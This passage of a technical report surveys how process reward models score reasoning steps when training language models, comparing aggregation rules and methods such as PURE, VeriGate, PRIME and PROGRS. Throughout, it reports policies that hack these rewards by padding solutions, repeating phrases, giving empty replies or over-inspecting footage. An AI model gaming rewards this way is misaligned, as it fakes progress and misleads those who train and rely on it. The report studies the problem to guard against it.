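In practice PURE uses a softer version. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and then adds them up as usual:

r*_i = score_i × exp(−score_i / T) / sum over j of exp(−score_j / T)

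As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which gives A a total of 0.85, closer to its mean than to its minimum. A step with a serious error would score far below the others and get nearly all the weight.

In one real training example, a policy answered a question about rotating a complex number with three planning steps and six calculation steps, and some of the calculations were wrong. When the step scores were summed, the update made the planning steps more likely and the wrong calculations less likely. Repeated over many problems, this teaches a policy to plan without solving anything. When the minimum step score was used instead, the update made all nine steps less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong one.

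Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives accuracy averaged over five maths benchmarks. In the last column, training also used a check on the final answer for 800 of the problems.

| Policy | Before training | Answer check on every problem | PRM alone, minimum | PRM, minimum, plus 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
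| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM-based runs needed only about 30% as many updates as runs trained with the answer check to reach the same accuracy. When the step scores were combined by sum instead of minimum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, even with 10% of answers checked. By update 80, its average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below that of the untrained policy.

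When the PRM was the sole reward, taking the minimum delayed hacking but did not prevent it. At about update 270 the policy began giving empty or irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday", much like the empty-sentence collapse in the previous section. Cheng and colleagues consider this inevitable for a PRM that scores each step without seeing later ones, because it cannot detect that a harmless opening is the whole answer. The table uses each run's best saved checkpoint, so the PRM-only results depend partly on stopping at the right time.

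The results with 10% of answers checked also need some caution. The 5-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC23, a 40-problem benchmark where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The lead averages only 0.6 points on the other four benchmarks. The leads for the other two policies are smaller but more convincing, because they are spread over more benchmarks. A comparison of temperatures also contains a labelling error somewhere, since its five scores for the mixed reward at T = 0.1 are the same as those the main results give for the PRM alone.

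Checking a small share of answers is not always enough. Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies under a similar reward with an answer check on 10% of the data, and the policies still collapsed.

The choice of rule can matter less when more answers are checked. According to *Logs of PURE*, the project's published training records, summing the step scores also trained stably when all 8,000 problems had known answers, and the policy averaged 51.2%. The main PURE setup averaged 50.9% with the same number of checked answers. With only 80, it gave 48.3%, the same as training on the answer check without a PRM.

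This result seems to conflict with the collapse that Gao and colleagues saw, since their training also checked the answer to every problem. The policy in the PURE logs was larger, was already tuned for maths, and had a different PRM and training algorithm, so it isn't clear which difference prevented a collapse. Checking every answer evidently doesn't always make it safe to sum step scores.

### Other ways to reward the wrong length

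The baseline can create a bad incentive even when the aggregation rule is sound. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting a baseline for every step, equal to the average step reward of the other solutions in the group. A solution with more steps had more subtracted from its reward, so the policy learned to avoid blank lines and write the whole solution as a single step. They fixed this by spreading the baseline over a fixed number of tokens, which does not depend on how the policy divides its text.

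The weight on the PRM matters as well. When Cheng and colleagues doubled it for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed within five updates, shortly after update 360. Long, highly repetitive solutions had begun to pass the answer check, so this time the verifiable reward helped reinforce the repetition. Giving those solutions zero reward helped little, because the policy found repetitive wording that the repetition detector missed.

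### Products as success probabilities

A product has a natural interpretation when each score is the probability that a step is sound given that all earlier steps were. Multiplying them gives the probability that the whole solution is sound. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built their method, conditional reward modelling, on this idea. Let h_t be the probability that step t puts the solution into a wrong state, from which it will not reach the right answer, given that no earlier step has done so. Then

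S_T = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_T)

is the probability that a solution of T steps ends in the right answer, and the reward for step t is

r_t = log(1 − h_t)

These rewards add up to log S_T. None is positive, so an extra step can never raise the total. If we read the scores in the example as values of 1 − h_t, A's rewards add up to −0.54 and B's to −0.62. Each harmless step in B lowers its total by about 0.05.

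The rule on its own still favours short solutions. B would overtake A if it were two steps shorter, and a solution with no steps would get the highest possible total, zero. The reward model's training should prevent this. Training raises S_T for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. For wrong solutions, it also raises the probability that the wrong state begins at the labelled step, using the same first-error formula as Gadetsky and colleagues. A model trained well on solutions like B should therefore lower at least one of their step scores, even though no step contains a false claim, which means the scores represent something closer to value than to validity.

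The labels for the first wrong step were essential. Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model by having it choose among sampled solutions to 500 MATH problems. Without those labels, accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, so the extra candidates only gave the model more chances to pick a bad solution. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range.

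They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 maths problems with no answer checks. Averaged over six benchmarks, conditional reward modelling reached 48.5%, PURE 42.2% and an ordinary PRM 36.9%. Policies trained on the ordinary PRM hacked it by repeating themselves. One answered a question about an arithmetic sequence, then wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" over and over. The policy trained with conditional reward modelling kept improving, and used phrases such as "let's check" more often as it improved.

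Adding answer checks raised the average for conditional reward modelling only slightly, to 49.7%. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems. Zhang and colleagues' plot shows their method performing roughly as well as a run on answer checks alone, but their benchmark results do not include such a run. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method beats other PRM rewards, but weaker evidence that it beats answer checks alone.

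The paper's theoretical argument also gives no protection against hacking here. It derives the step reward from potential-based reward shaping, which assigns a number, called a potential, to every partial solution and rewards each step with the change in potential. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The changes add up to the final potential minus the starting one, so the result requires every finished solution to end with the same potential. In conditional reward modelling the final potential is log S_T, which is −0.54 for A and −0.62 for B, so the step rewards can change which solution wins. Without answer checks they have to, because no other reward separates the solutions.

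### Deleting a step

If every score is below 1, deleting a step always raises a product, unless the scores of the remaining steps fall in response. Deleting the 0.8 step from A raises its product from 0.58 to 0.73, and deleting any other step raises it to 0.65. In general, removing step k from a solution with T steps changes the logarithm of the product by

−log(score_k)

and the logarithm of the geometric mean by

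(average log score − log(score_k)) / (T − 1)

The first quantity is positive for any score below 1. The second is positive only if the deleted step scored below the solution's geometric mean, so deleting a step that scored above the mean lowers it. In A, removing one of the 0.9 steps lowers the geometric mean from 0.874 to 0.865. The minimum rises only if the deleted step was the single worst one.

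*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026), an October 2026 audit by an independent researcher, measured how much this matters when a PRM chooses among 32 solutions. For each problem, the test deletes one step from one solution, has the PRM rescore the shortened text, and puts it into the pool in place of another candidate to see whether the choice changes. Rescoring is important because a PRM may give later steps lower scores when a needed step is missing.

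Zheng ran the test with seven scoring models on two sets of maths problems. In all 14 combinations, the choice changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The gap averaged 9.6 percentage points and was statistically significant in 11 combinations. The choice also changed more often under the product than under the minimum or the last step. The gap between the product and the geometric mean varied widely. For a small InternLM2 model, the choice changed on 32.6% of GSM8K problems under the product and 5.9% under the geometric mean. For Qwen's PRM the figures were 4.0% and 3.2%, a difference that could easily be chance.

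The instability did not reduce accuracy much where Zheng could measure it. On unedited solutions scored by Qwen's PRM, selecting by the product or by the geometric mean gave a right answer for 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On MATH, the product gave a right answer for 372 of 500 problems and the geometric mean for 369. The PRMs' scores were also partly sensitive to missing reasoning, since deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one.

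The audit covers only selection, and Zheng makes no claim about training. A policy trained on the product of step scores would have a direct incentive to leave out steps, and the algebra suggests that it could learn to do so. But a researcher chose which steps to delete in the audit. A trained policy might find a more effective way to shorten its work, or skipping steps might reduce its outcome reward too much to be worthwhile.

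### Rewards that cannot change the winner

Clip, Delta and the minimum limit how much a PRM can add to a solution's return. A stricter approach makes the PRM's total contribution the same for every solution, so the outcome reward alone decides which solution scores highest. Researchers call this optimality-preserving shaping because the extra reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two such methods to PRMs. The simpler one subtracts from each step score the mean score of its own solution. If m is that mean and K the number of steps,

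r_t = score_t − m

sum of all r_t = (sum of all scores) − K × m = 0

The second line follows because m is the sum of the scores divided by K. A's mean is 0.875, so its step rewards are 0.025, −0.075, 0.025 and 0.025, which add up to zero. B's twelve steps all score the same, so each gets exactly zero. They would still get zero if B had more steps with the same score, or if the PRM scored them all at 0.99. The table adds an outcome reward of 1 for A and compares the totals.

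| Rule, with an outcome reward | A (right) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 11.4 |
| Clip, η = 0.85 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Delta | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| Mean-centring | 1 | 0 |

Delta also ranks A first in this example, but it leaves a small preference among equally correct solutions, since each keeps the score of its first step. Mean-centring removes this preference. The other method, ADOPS, keeps the original step scores unless they would change the result. In that case, it raises the PRM reward of a correct solution, or lowers that of a wrong one, by enough to keep every wrong solution below the correct ones.

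Forbes and colleagues tested these rules on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from a multi-subject exam benchmark. Each step has a label of 1 or −1, which they used as the PRM score. For each question, they checked whether the correct solutions, and only those, had the highest return. The figures are percentages of all solutions.

| Reward | Right, in top place | Wrong, below top | Wrong, in top place | Right, below top |
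|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original step labels plus outcome | 7.4 | 44.6 | 3.2 | 44.8 |
| Delta plus outcome | 51.6 | 34.2 | 13.5 | 0.6 |
| Mean-centring plus outcome | 52.2 | 47.8 | 0 | 0 |
| ADOPS plus outcome | 52.2 | 47.8 | 0 | 0 |

Much of the 44.8% may be harmless. If a question has several right solutions, the one with the most good steps ranks first under the original reward, and all the others count as errors. The 3.2% is more worrying than it seems. It amounts to about 2,700 wrong solutions, and because each question usually has only one top place, a wrong solution may have come first on nearly half of the questions.

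Delta's 13.5% probably depends on the test as much as on the rule. With labels of 1 and −1, a wrong solution with a good first step earns 1 in total, and a right solution with a good first step earns 2. Right solutions with a bad first step seem to be rare, so many of the wrong solutions in top place probably belong to questions for which the dataset has no right solution. The scale matters too, because a right solution whose first step is labelled −1 earns 0 and loses to a wrong one with a good first step. Gao and colleagues used scores between 0 and 1 and a reward of 5, so this could not happen in their setup.

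The zeros for mean-centring follow from the algebra, so the test confirms the calculation but adds no evidence about training. Forbes and colleagues analysed stored solutions and trained no policy. The guarantee should still hold for the total returns of new solutions that a policy writes during training, but it doesn't show whether the PRM would help that policy learn.

### What the guarantee leaves out

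The guarantee depends on a reliable outcome reward. If the answer check accepts a wrong answer, or a right answer after pages of repetition, mean-centring prevents the PRM's scores from offsetting that reward. On a problem with no checkable answer, every solution gets a total of zero, so the PRM's scores cannot favour the better ones. Optimality-preserving shaping therefore cannot extend training to open-ended problems, though doing so is one of the main reasons for wanting a PRM.

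The method also depends on giving each step its own credit. Ordinary GRPO uses only a solution's total reward, and the PRM's mean-centred step scores sum to zero, so the PRM has no effect, even when every solution in the group is wrong.

Crediting each step with the rewards from that point onward does let the PRM influence training. In A, the credits from the PRM are 0, −0.025, 0.05 and 0.025, so the weak second step gets the least. But the guarantee covers the total return, and these credits can reward something else. Since the centred rewards add up to zero, the credit for step t can be rewritten as

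sum of (score_i − m) for i ≥ t = (t − 1) × m − (sum of the scores before step t)

The scores before step t are already fixed when the policy writes that step, so the last term does not affect the direction of the policy's average update. The remaining term, (t − 1) × m, rewards the policy for raising the average score of the whole solution, more strongly at later steps.

A policy can gain reward by padding its solutions. Suppose a solution has fifty steps that average 0.875, and the policy appends fifty harmless steps at 0.95. The mean rises to 0.9125, and the PRM's credit for the first added step is 50 × (0.95 − 0.9125), or about 1.9, which is more than the outcome reward of 1 for a right answer. Applying Clip first would remove most of this incentive, because steps at 0.95 would then score no higher than the good steps before them. None of these papers reports training a policy on that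 combination.

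## Step scores used next to a check on the final answer

Mean-centring stops a PRM from changing which solution scores highest, but nobody has shown that a policy learns more with it than without it. Other teams have trained policies on a verifiable reward and step scores together, with looser rules for giving the verifiable reward priority. Some use the PRM only where the answer check gives no signal, and others use it only to rank solutions that share an outcome. Each method should be judged by whether it beats the same run without step scores.

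### Using the PRM only when every answer fails

Agrawal and colleagues designed VeriGate for the groups in which GRPO has nothing to compare. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem and a program checks the answers. If some are right and some wrong, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO and the PRM plays no part. If all eight are right, the policy gets no push from the reward. If all eight are wrong, the PRM scores every step, and VeriGate adds up the scores from each step to the end of its solution. For step j of solution i,

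c_(i,j) = score_(i,j) + score_(i,j+1) + … + score of the last step

The sum credits a step for what it leads to, so a promising step that goes nowhere should earn less than a dull one that sets up good work. VeriGate then pools the sums from all the steps of all eight solutions and normalises them:

A_(i,j) = (c_(i,j) − mean of the pooled sums) / (standard deviation of the pooled sums)

Every token in a step takes that step's advantage.

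Groups in which every attempt fails are common for a weak policy. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed all its attempts on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of DAPO-MATH problems, and a full pass of GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. The PRM would therefore direct the training on about four in five DAPO-MATH problems, where it is also less reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that its scores separated right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well on MATH, but that many right solutions to DAPO-MATH problems scored low.

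They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH for 900 updates. The table gives the policy's accuracy on MATH and its average accuracy over six maths benchmarks. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias in GRPO's updates and uses no PRM.

| Training reward | Average of six | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check (GRPO) | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| Answer check (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% | 44.4% |
| Product of step scores on every problem | 10.0% | 14.2% |
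| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% | 39.6% |
| VeriGate's step credit on every problem | 21.7% | 34.0% |
| VeriGate without the future sums | 25.3% | 38.4% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 41.6% |

The gate matters far more than the way VeriGate assigns credit. The product of step scores ruined the policy when applied to every problem, but with a gate it did slightly better than GRPO. VeriGate's full method beat GRPO by 3.0 points overall, and more than two thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO achieved most of the overall gain without a PRM and did better than VeriGate on MATH.

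The abstract reports gains of about 20% for this policy and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These are averages of relative gains, which small benchmarks can inflate. The larger policy's average accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.6%. On AIME it solved three of 30 problems instead of two, and that one extra problem accounts for about 8 of the 12 points of average relative gain. Agrawal and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so a reader cannot tell how much of either gain is due to chance.

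An experiment on hard problems gives better evidence that the PRM's scores carry information. The researchers collected 2,969 MATH problems that the small policy still failed on every attempt after a pass of GRPO, and trained only on those. GRPO with the answer check reached 20.0% on the MATH test and VeriGate reached 35.0%. The product of step scores did as well as VeriGate, at 36.4%. But all three policies still solved almost none of the hard problems, so the PRM had not yet taught the policy to solve problems that it failed to learn with the answer check.

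### A padded wrong answer

Agrawal and colleagues give a proof that VeriGate prevents one kind of reward hacking. Suppose the policy adopts a style that turns every sum c for a problem into a × c + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a, so both constants cancel. Every advantage stays the same, and the policy gains nothing from the style.

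The proof covers the sums, but the PRM's errors occur in the step scores. If a confident tone adds 0.05 to every step score, the first sum rises by 0.2 for a four-step solution and by 0.6 for a twelve-step solution. The longer solution's sum rises by 0.4 more, even though the PRM's error was the same at every step.

Padding is a harder test, because it changes one solution and leaves the rest of the group alone. Take solution B from the previous section, whose twelve harmless steps each score 0.95 and never reach an answer. Put it in a group with C, an honest attempt with three sound steps at 0.9 and an error in the last step, which scores 0.2. Both are wrong, so the gate lets the PRM in. (A group of two keeps the arithmetic short.)

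| Solution | Sums c, first step to last | Advantages, first step to last |
|---|---|---|
| C, honest attempt | 2.9, 2.0, 1.1, 0.2 | −0.60, −0.86, −1.12, −1.37 |
| B, padded | 11.4 down to 0.95 | +1.82 down to −1.16 |

The first seven steps of B get positive advantages, and all four steps of C get negative ones, even though three of them were sound. Much of this happens because B is longer. If B had stopped after four steps, the first two steps of C would also have had positive advantages.

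VeriGate assigns credit in the standard way for maximising a sum of rewards. Subtracting a common baseline and dividing by a positive number change the size and noise of the updates but barely affect their average direction. On problems that the policy always fails, VeriGate therefore trains it to raise the sum of its step scores. Gao and colleagues' policy learned to pad its solutions with single words when it was trained this way.

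VeriGate did not collapse in this way, and even without the gate it scored only about 6 points lower than GRPO on MATH. The small policy could write at most 512 tokens per solution, which left little room for padding. The gate also returns a problem to the answer check as soon as one sample is right. But VeriGate's test for hacking would probably have missed padding, because it measured the product of the step scores, which falls with every added step. Longer runs with a higher token limit would be more informative.

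### A reward model that learns as the policy changes

VeriGate keeps its PRM fixed while the policy changes, which avoids the retraining that DeepSeek objected to. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which removes the need for step labels, a large part of the work of retraining.

PRIME's reward model is a language model that starts as a copy of the policy. Its reward for a token compares the probability that it gives the token with the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. Up to a constant factor,

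reward of token t = log (probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model)

The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. Training raises this score for solutions with right answers and lowers it for solutions with wrong ones, so the network learns only from outcome labels. A step's score is the sum of its token rewards, so the method can split a solution into steps at any point.

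In each round of training, the policy samples several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the reward model learns from these new labels. The policy's update then combines the token rewards with the outcome reward. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME measures each solution against the average of the others in its group and leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

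A fixed PRM that gives blank pages 0.65 will do so for the whole run. PRIME would train its reward model on the blank pages in the next batch with the label "wrong", which would lower their score. The answer check doesn't catch bad arguments that reach the right number, though, so training on those teaches the reward model to score bad arguments highly.

DeepSeek's objection about compute still partly applies. PRIME gets its labels from the answer checks that training already runs, and it needs no separate phase for training a reward model. But it has to keep a second network about the size of the policy, as PPO does, run it on every solution and update it in every round. Some savings are possible. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, the 2024 paper on which PRIME builds, found that leaving out the reference model didn't hurt accuracy when the reward model was used to choose among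 finished answers. It also found that adding step labels to the training brought no further improvement.

*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) argues that the token rewards have high variance because one outcome label is spread over hundreds of tokens. It also cites theoretical work finding that such rewards fit their training data as well as those of ordinary PRMs but often generalise poorly. Continually updating the reward model makes poor generalisation less of a problem, since the model only has to score the policy's current output accurately.

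Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions and then trained it with PRIME, which improved on the fine-tuned model by an average of 15.1%. The final policy beat Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of the training data. According to the policy's Hugging Face page, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, PRIME used no separate data for its reward model, while Alibaba used 618,000 examples to train one with 72 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning, PRIME used 150,000 problems with 4 samples each, and Alibaba used 66,000 with 32 each.

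That is impressively efficient, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the step rewards. The 15.1% includes whatever the answer check would have achieved alone. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for several policies built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including the PRIME policy and one from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that trained on rule-based rewards. The two tie on both AIME exams, and SimpleRL-Zoo leads on the other four benchmarks, including by 82.4% to 79.2% on MATH and 62.5% to 57.8% on AMC. These scores show that a 7-billion-parameter policy could match PRIME's without step rewards, but they don't show that PRIME's step rewards were useless, because the projects used different data and settings.

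### Reducing the PRM's weight during training

A PRM that helps early in a training run can do harm later in the same run. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) saw this in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, when they trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, to edit film trailers with software tools. The model had four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them to a target length (the rough cut), and adding sound and transitions (the fine cut). Before training, it took about 87 turns on a fine cut and 15 to 22 on each of the other tasks.

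A program scores the choice and order of shots by comparing them with the released trailer. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, supplies 60% of the outcome score for a rough cut and all of it for a fine cut, so for the longest task the outcome reward is itself a learned verifier. A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn three times to produce the step scores. The advantage of turn t in attempt i was

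A_(i,t) = outcome advantage of attempt i + λ × (score_(i,t) − mean at turn t) / (standard deviation at turn t)

where the mean and standard deviation come from all the attempts at the same task when they reach turn t. One policy trained with λ = 0.5 throughout its 50 updates. Another kept λ at 0.5 until update 20, then lowered it to zero by update 30 and finished on the outcome reward alone. The table shows average scores on 81 tasks from films that the policies had not seen, and the share of attempts that ran out of budget.

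| Training reward | Choosing shots | Rough cut | Fine cut | All tasks | Ran out of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Outcome and step scores, fixed weight | 0.482 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Outcome and step scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.804 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The policy had learned to inspect the footage thoroughly but kept inspecting it for too long. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, against 52 for the policy trained on the outcome reward alone, and in nearly half its attempts it never delivered an edit. It scored 0.482 on choosing shots, barely above the 0.478 that selecting every candidate would have scored. Each extra look at the footage was probably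 reasonable on its own, so a judge scoring single turns had little basis for a low score.

Reducing the weight to zero prevented most of the damage and kept some useful behavior, such as looking at more frames, but 6.2% of attempts still ran out of budget. Nearly all of the gain over the outcome reward came from the fine cut task. The other three tasks averaged 0.568 with the step scores and 0.559 without them.

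Zhao and colleagues suggest that the fine cut benefits because its attempts mix good and bad turns. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash label the untrained policy's turns as positive, neutral or negative, and measured the mixture in each attempt as

2 × min(positive turns, negative turns) / (positive turns + negative turns)

which is 0 when all the marked turns agree and 1 when they split evenly. The fine cut averaged 0.65 and the other tasks 0.30 to 0.39. If one reward covers a whole attempt, mixed attempts are where it misleads the policy most. The explanation is plausible, but the model that measured the mixture was also the source of the step scores.

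The researchers chose the schedule's window, from update 20 to 30, after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so a team with a different task would need its own failed run to find the right moment. Each score averages four evaluations of one final policy and does not measure how much a second training run would differ.

Li, Wang and colleagues keep the PRM's weight fixed and rely on the aggregation rule for protection. Their Step-GRPO reward combines scores for format, a right answer and the PRM's assessment in the ratio 1:4:3. The PRM's part is a weighted average of the step scores that gives early steps more weight, divided by ln(n + e) for a solution of n steps. Of the two solutions from the previous section, A (right, four steps) would earn about 0.46 from the PRM and B (padded, twelve steps) 0.35, so padding lowers the reward. The PRM's part can reach at most about 0.76, which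 adds 2.3 to the reward after weighting, compared with 4 for a right answer, so a wrong solution can never outscore a right one.

The same divisor rewards giving up early on problems the policy cannot solve, since a single harmless sentence scored at 0.95 would earn a reward of 0.72. The published results don't show this happening. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 was trained on about 11,000 problems for an estimated $38. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, and its average solution on that exam shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. But the main comparisons are with policies that other teams trained on other data, so how much of the gain came from the PRM is uncertain.

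### Ranking solutions that share an outcome

Another approach lets the PRM compare wrong solutions with each other but never lets it reward them as a group. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati call their version PROGRS. It averages a solution's step scores, with a penalty for scores that jump around within groups of three steps, to get a process score S. The solution's advantage is then

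A = outcome advantage + λ × S, if the answer is right

A = outcome advantage + λ × (S − mean S of the wrong solutions in the group), if it is wrong

In one example, the policy had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, but the right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Its tidy argument earned S = 0.736. The other wrong solutions scored nearly as well, with a mean of 0.643, so this one's bonus shrank to 0.093.

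The subtraction changes the average update because it applies only to wrong solutions. An equal bonus for every wrong solution makes wrong answers more likely on average, and subtracting the mean removes that effect. This explains why the method works better than noise reduction does. The paper describes the subtraction as reducing noise without changing the average update, which would be true if the mean were subtracted from every solution, right or wrong.

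The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems and averaged results over ten random seeds. Their baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using only a check on the final answer.

| Training reward | Samples per problem | Average of six benchmarks | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 8 | 30.7% | 68.4% |
| Answer check | 16 | 31.5% | 69.7% |
| PROGRS without subtracting the mean | 8 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
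| PROGRS without the penalty for jumps | 8 | 32.5% | 71.8% |
| PROGRS | 4 | 34.4% | 74.1% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 35.6% | 74.9% |

In the row with 16 samples, the baseline gets nearly as much compute as the run with the PRM. Doubling the samples gained less than a point, while PROGRS gained nearly five. The match is inexact because the PRM has several times as many parameters as the policy, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency figures do not fully account for the compute needed to run it.

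The advantage disappeared when the experiment was repeated with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS with eight samples averaged 42.1%, and the better of the two answer-check runs averaged 42.6%. PROGRS scored higher on MATH (81.5% to 77.3%) and lower on AMC (57.0% to 66.0%). VeriGate's gain also shrank at 7 billion parameters, which fits the idea that step scores help weak policies most.

PROGRS is less vulnerable to padding than VeriGate because it averages the step scores. In the group with B and the honest attempt C, B averages 0.95 and C averages 0.73, so B still gets the positive advantage. But the gap does not widen as B gets longer.

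*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to right answers, because GRPO learns nothing from a group whose solutions are all right, just as it learns nothing from one whose solutions are all wrong. As Qwen2.5-7B improved under GRPO, the share of its samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, and its accuracy on OlympiadBench peaked at 46.3% and then fell to 43.0%. PAPO has a judge model with 20 billion parameters grade the reasoning in each right solution 0, 0.5 or 1. It normalises these grades among the right solutions only and adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage, so a fluent but wrong solution gets nothing from the judge.

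The judge on its own was as easy to hack as any PRM. A policy trained on its grades alone reached 44.0% on OlympiadBench, then wrote increasingly long solutions, and within 100 updates its accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% while its reward neared the maximum. Multiplying the grade by the answer check prevented the collapse but gave only 46.7%, barely more than the answer check alone. Keeping the two normalisations separate gave 51.3%, and a larger judge with a finer scale gave 54.7%. Tan and colleagues repeated their main runs with three seeds, and PAPO's average across three maths competitions and MATH was above the baseline's by 2.1 points at 3 billion parameters, 3.6 at 7 billion and 4.9 at 14 billion. The gains from VeriGate and PROGRS shrank as models got larger, but PAPO's grew, perhaps because a stronger policy produces more groups in which several solutions are right.

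PAPO's judge grades whole solutions and sees a reference solution, so in this report's terms it is a learned verifier, although the paper calls it a PRM. The result supports using a learned score alongside an answer check, but it is only indirect evidence about step scores.

### Gains that random rewards also produce

Much of the evidence for PRMs comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, which may be poor models to test them on. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen-Math models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random, as Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) note in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*. So when accuracy rises after training on step scores, the scores may have contributed little.

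Gorbett and Shirazi ran a similar control on a different task. They trained a general Qwen model with half a billion parameters to follow open-ended instructions, using a second model's probabilities as the reward. When the second model had random weights, judges still preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 55.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Every reward model with trained weights did better, at about 59% or more, but the random weights had produced a good part of the gain seen with the weakest of them.

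This most weakens results that compare a policy with its own starting point, such as PRIME's 15.1% improvement. It weakens comparisons with an answer check less, because both runs would include any gain that arises regardless of the reward. That gain could still differ between the runs, because a dense reward also updates the policy on problems where the answer check gives no signal, and so may produce more of the gain that has nothing to do with the PRM's judgement. This concern applies to PROGRS at both of its policy sizes and to many of the results for uPRM, PURE and conditional reward modelling. It applies less to VeriGate, whose main runs used the general Qwen2.5 models. The effect may also depend on the setup, because Rahman and colleagues saw no improvement when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards.

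The direct control is to replace a method's learned scores with random numbers and leave the rest unchanged. Neither VeriGate nor PROGRS reports such a run. Tan and colleagues ran this control on PAPO with Qwen2.5-7B, and the policy did worse than one trained with plain GRPO. They also tested a version that graded correct answers by length. It reached 47.0% on OlympiadBench and then fell to 40.5%, while PAPO finished at 49.7%. PAPO also improved SmolLM3-3B, which is not a Qwen model, from 68.2% to 73.4% on OlympiadBench. No method that scores individual steps has yet passed the same set of controls.

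## What laboratories reward instead

A simpler alternative to a PRM is to make the reward for the complete answer as reliable as possible and use any spare compute for more attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* takes this approach. It concludes that a pretrained model already has much of the ability it needs, and that bringing it out takes hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't list step scores as a requirement. The approach is limited by the quality of the verifier, which is easy to build for numerical answers but much harder to build for proofs or essays.

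### The rewards behind DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with two equally weighted rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. For R1, its more readable successor, DeepSeek kept these rules for reasoning questions and added learned reward models for everything else.

| Kind of question | Number | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
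| Maths with a definite answer | 26,000 | Matching the known answer |
| Programming contests and bug fixes | 25,000 | Passing tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 22,000 | Choosing the right option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Passing an automatic check |
| General requests, such as writing | 66,000 | A high score from a helpfulness model |
| Requests that test for harm | 12,000 | A high score from a safety model |

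The team also rewarded R1 for the share of its words that were in the right language, because R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese.

A rule contains no learned judgement for a policy to exploit, so it doesn't need retraining, and it takes almost no compute to run. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU hours, which the team prices at $202,000, and nearly all of that would have gone to generating solutions and updating the policy.

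The policy's starting ability probably mattered as much as the rules. R1-Zero started with 15.6% accuracy on AIME. If it had that accuracy on every problem, all 16 samples would fail only 7% of the time. On the hardest level of MATH, its accuracy rose from about 55% to about 90%. For a policy this strong, an answer check gives a usable signal on most questions from the first update, and there are few groups in which every sample fails and a PRM could supply the missing signal.

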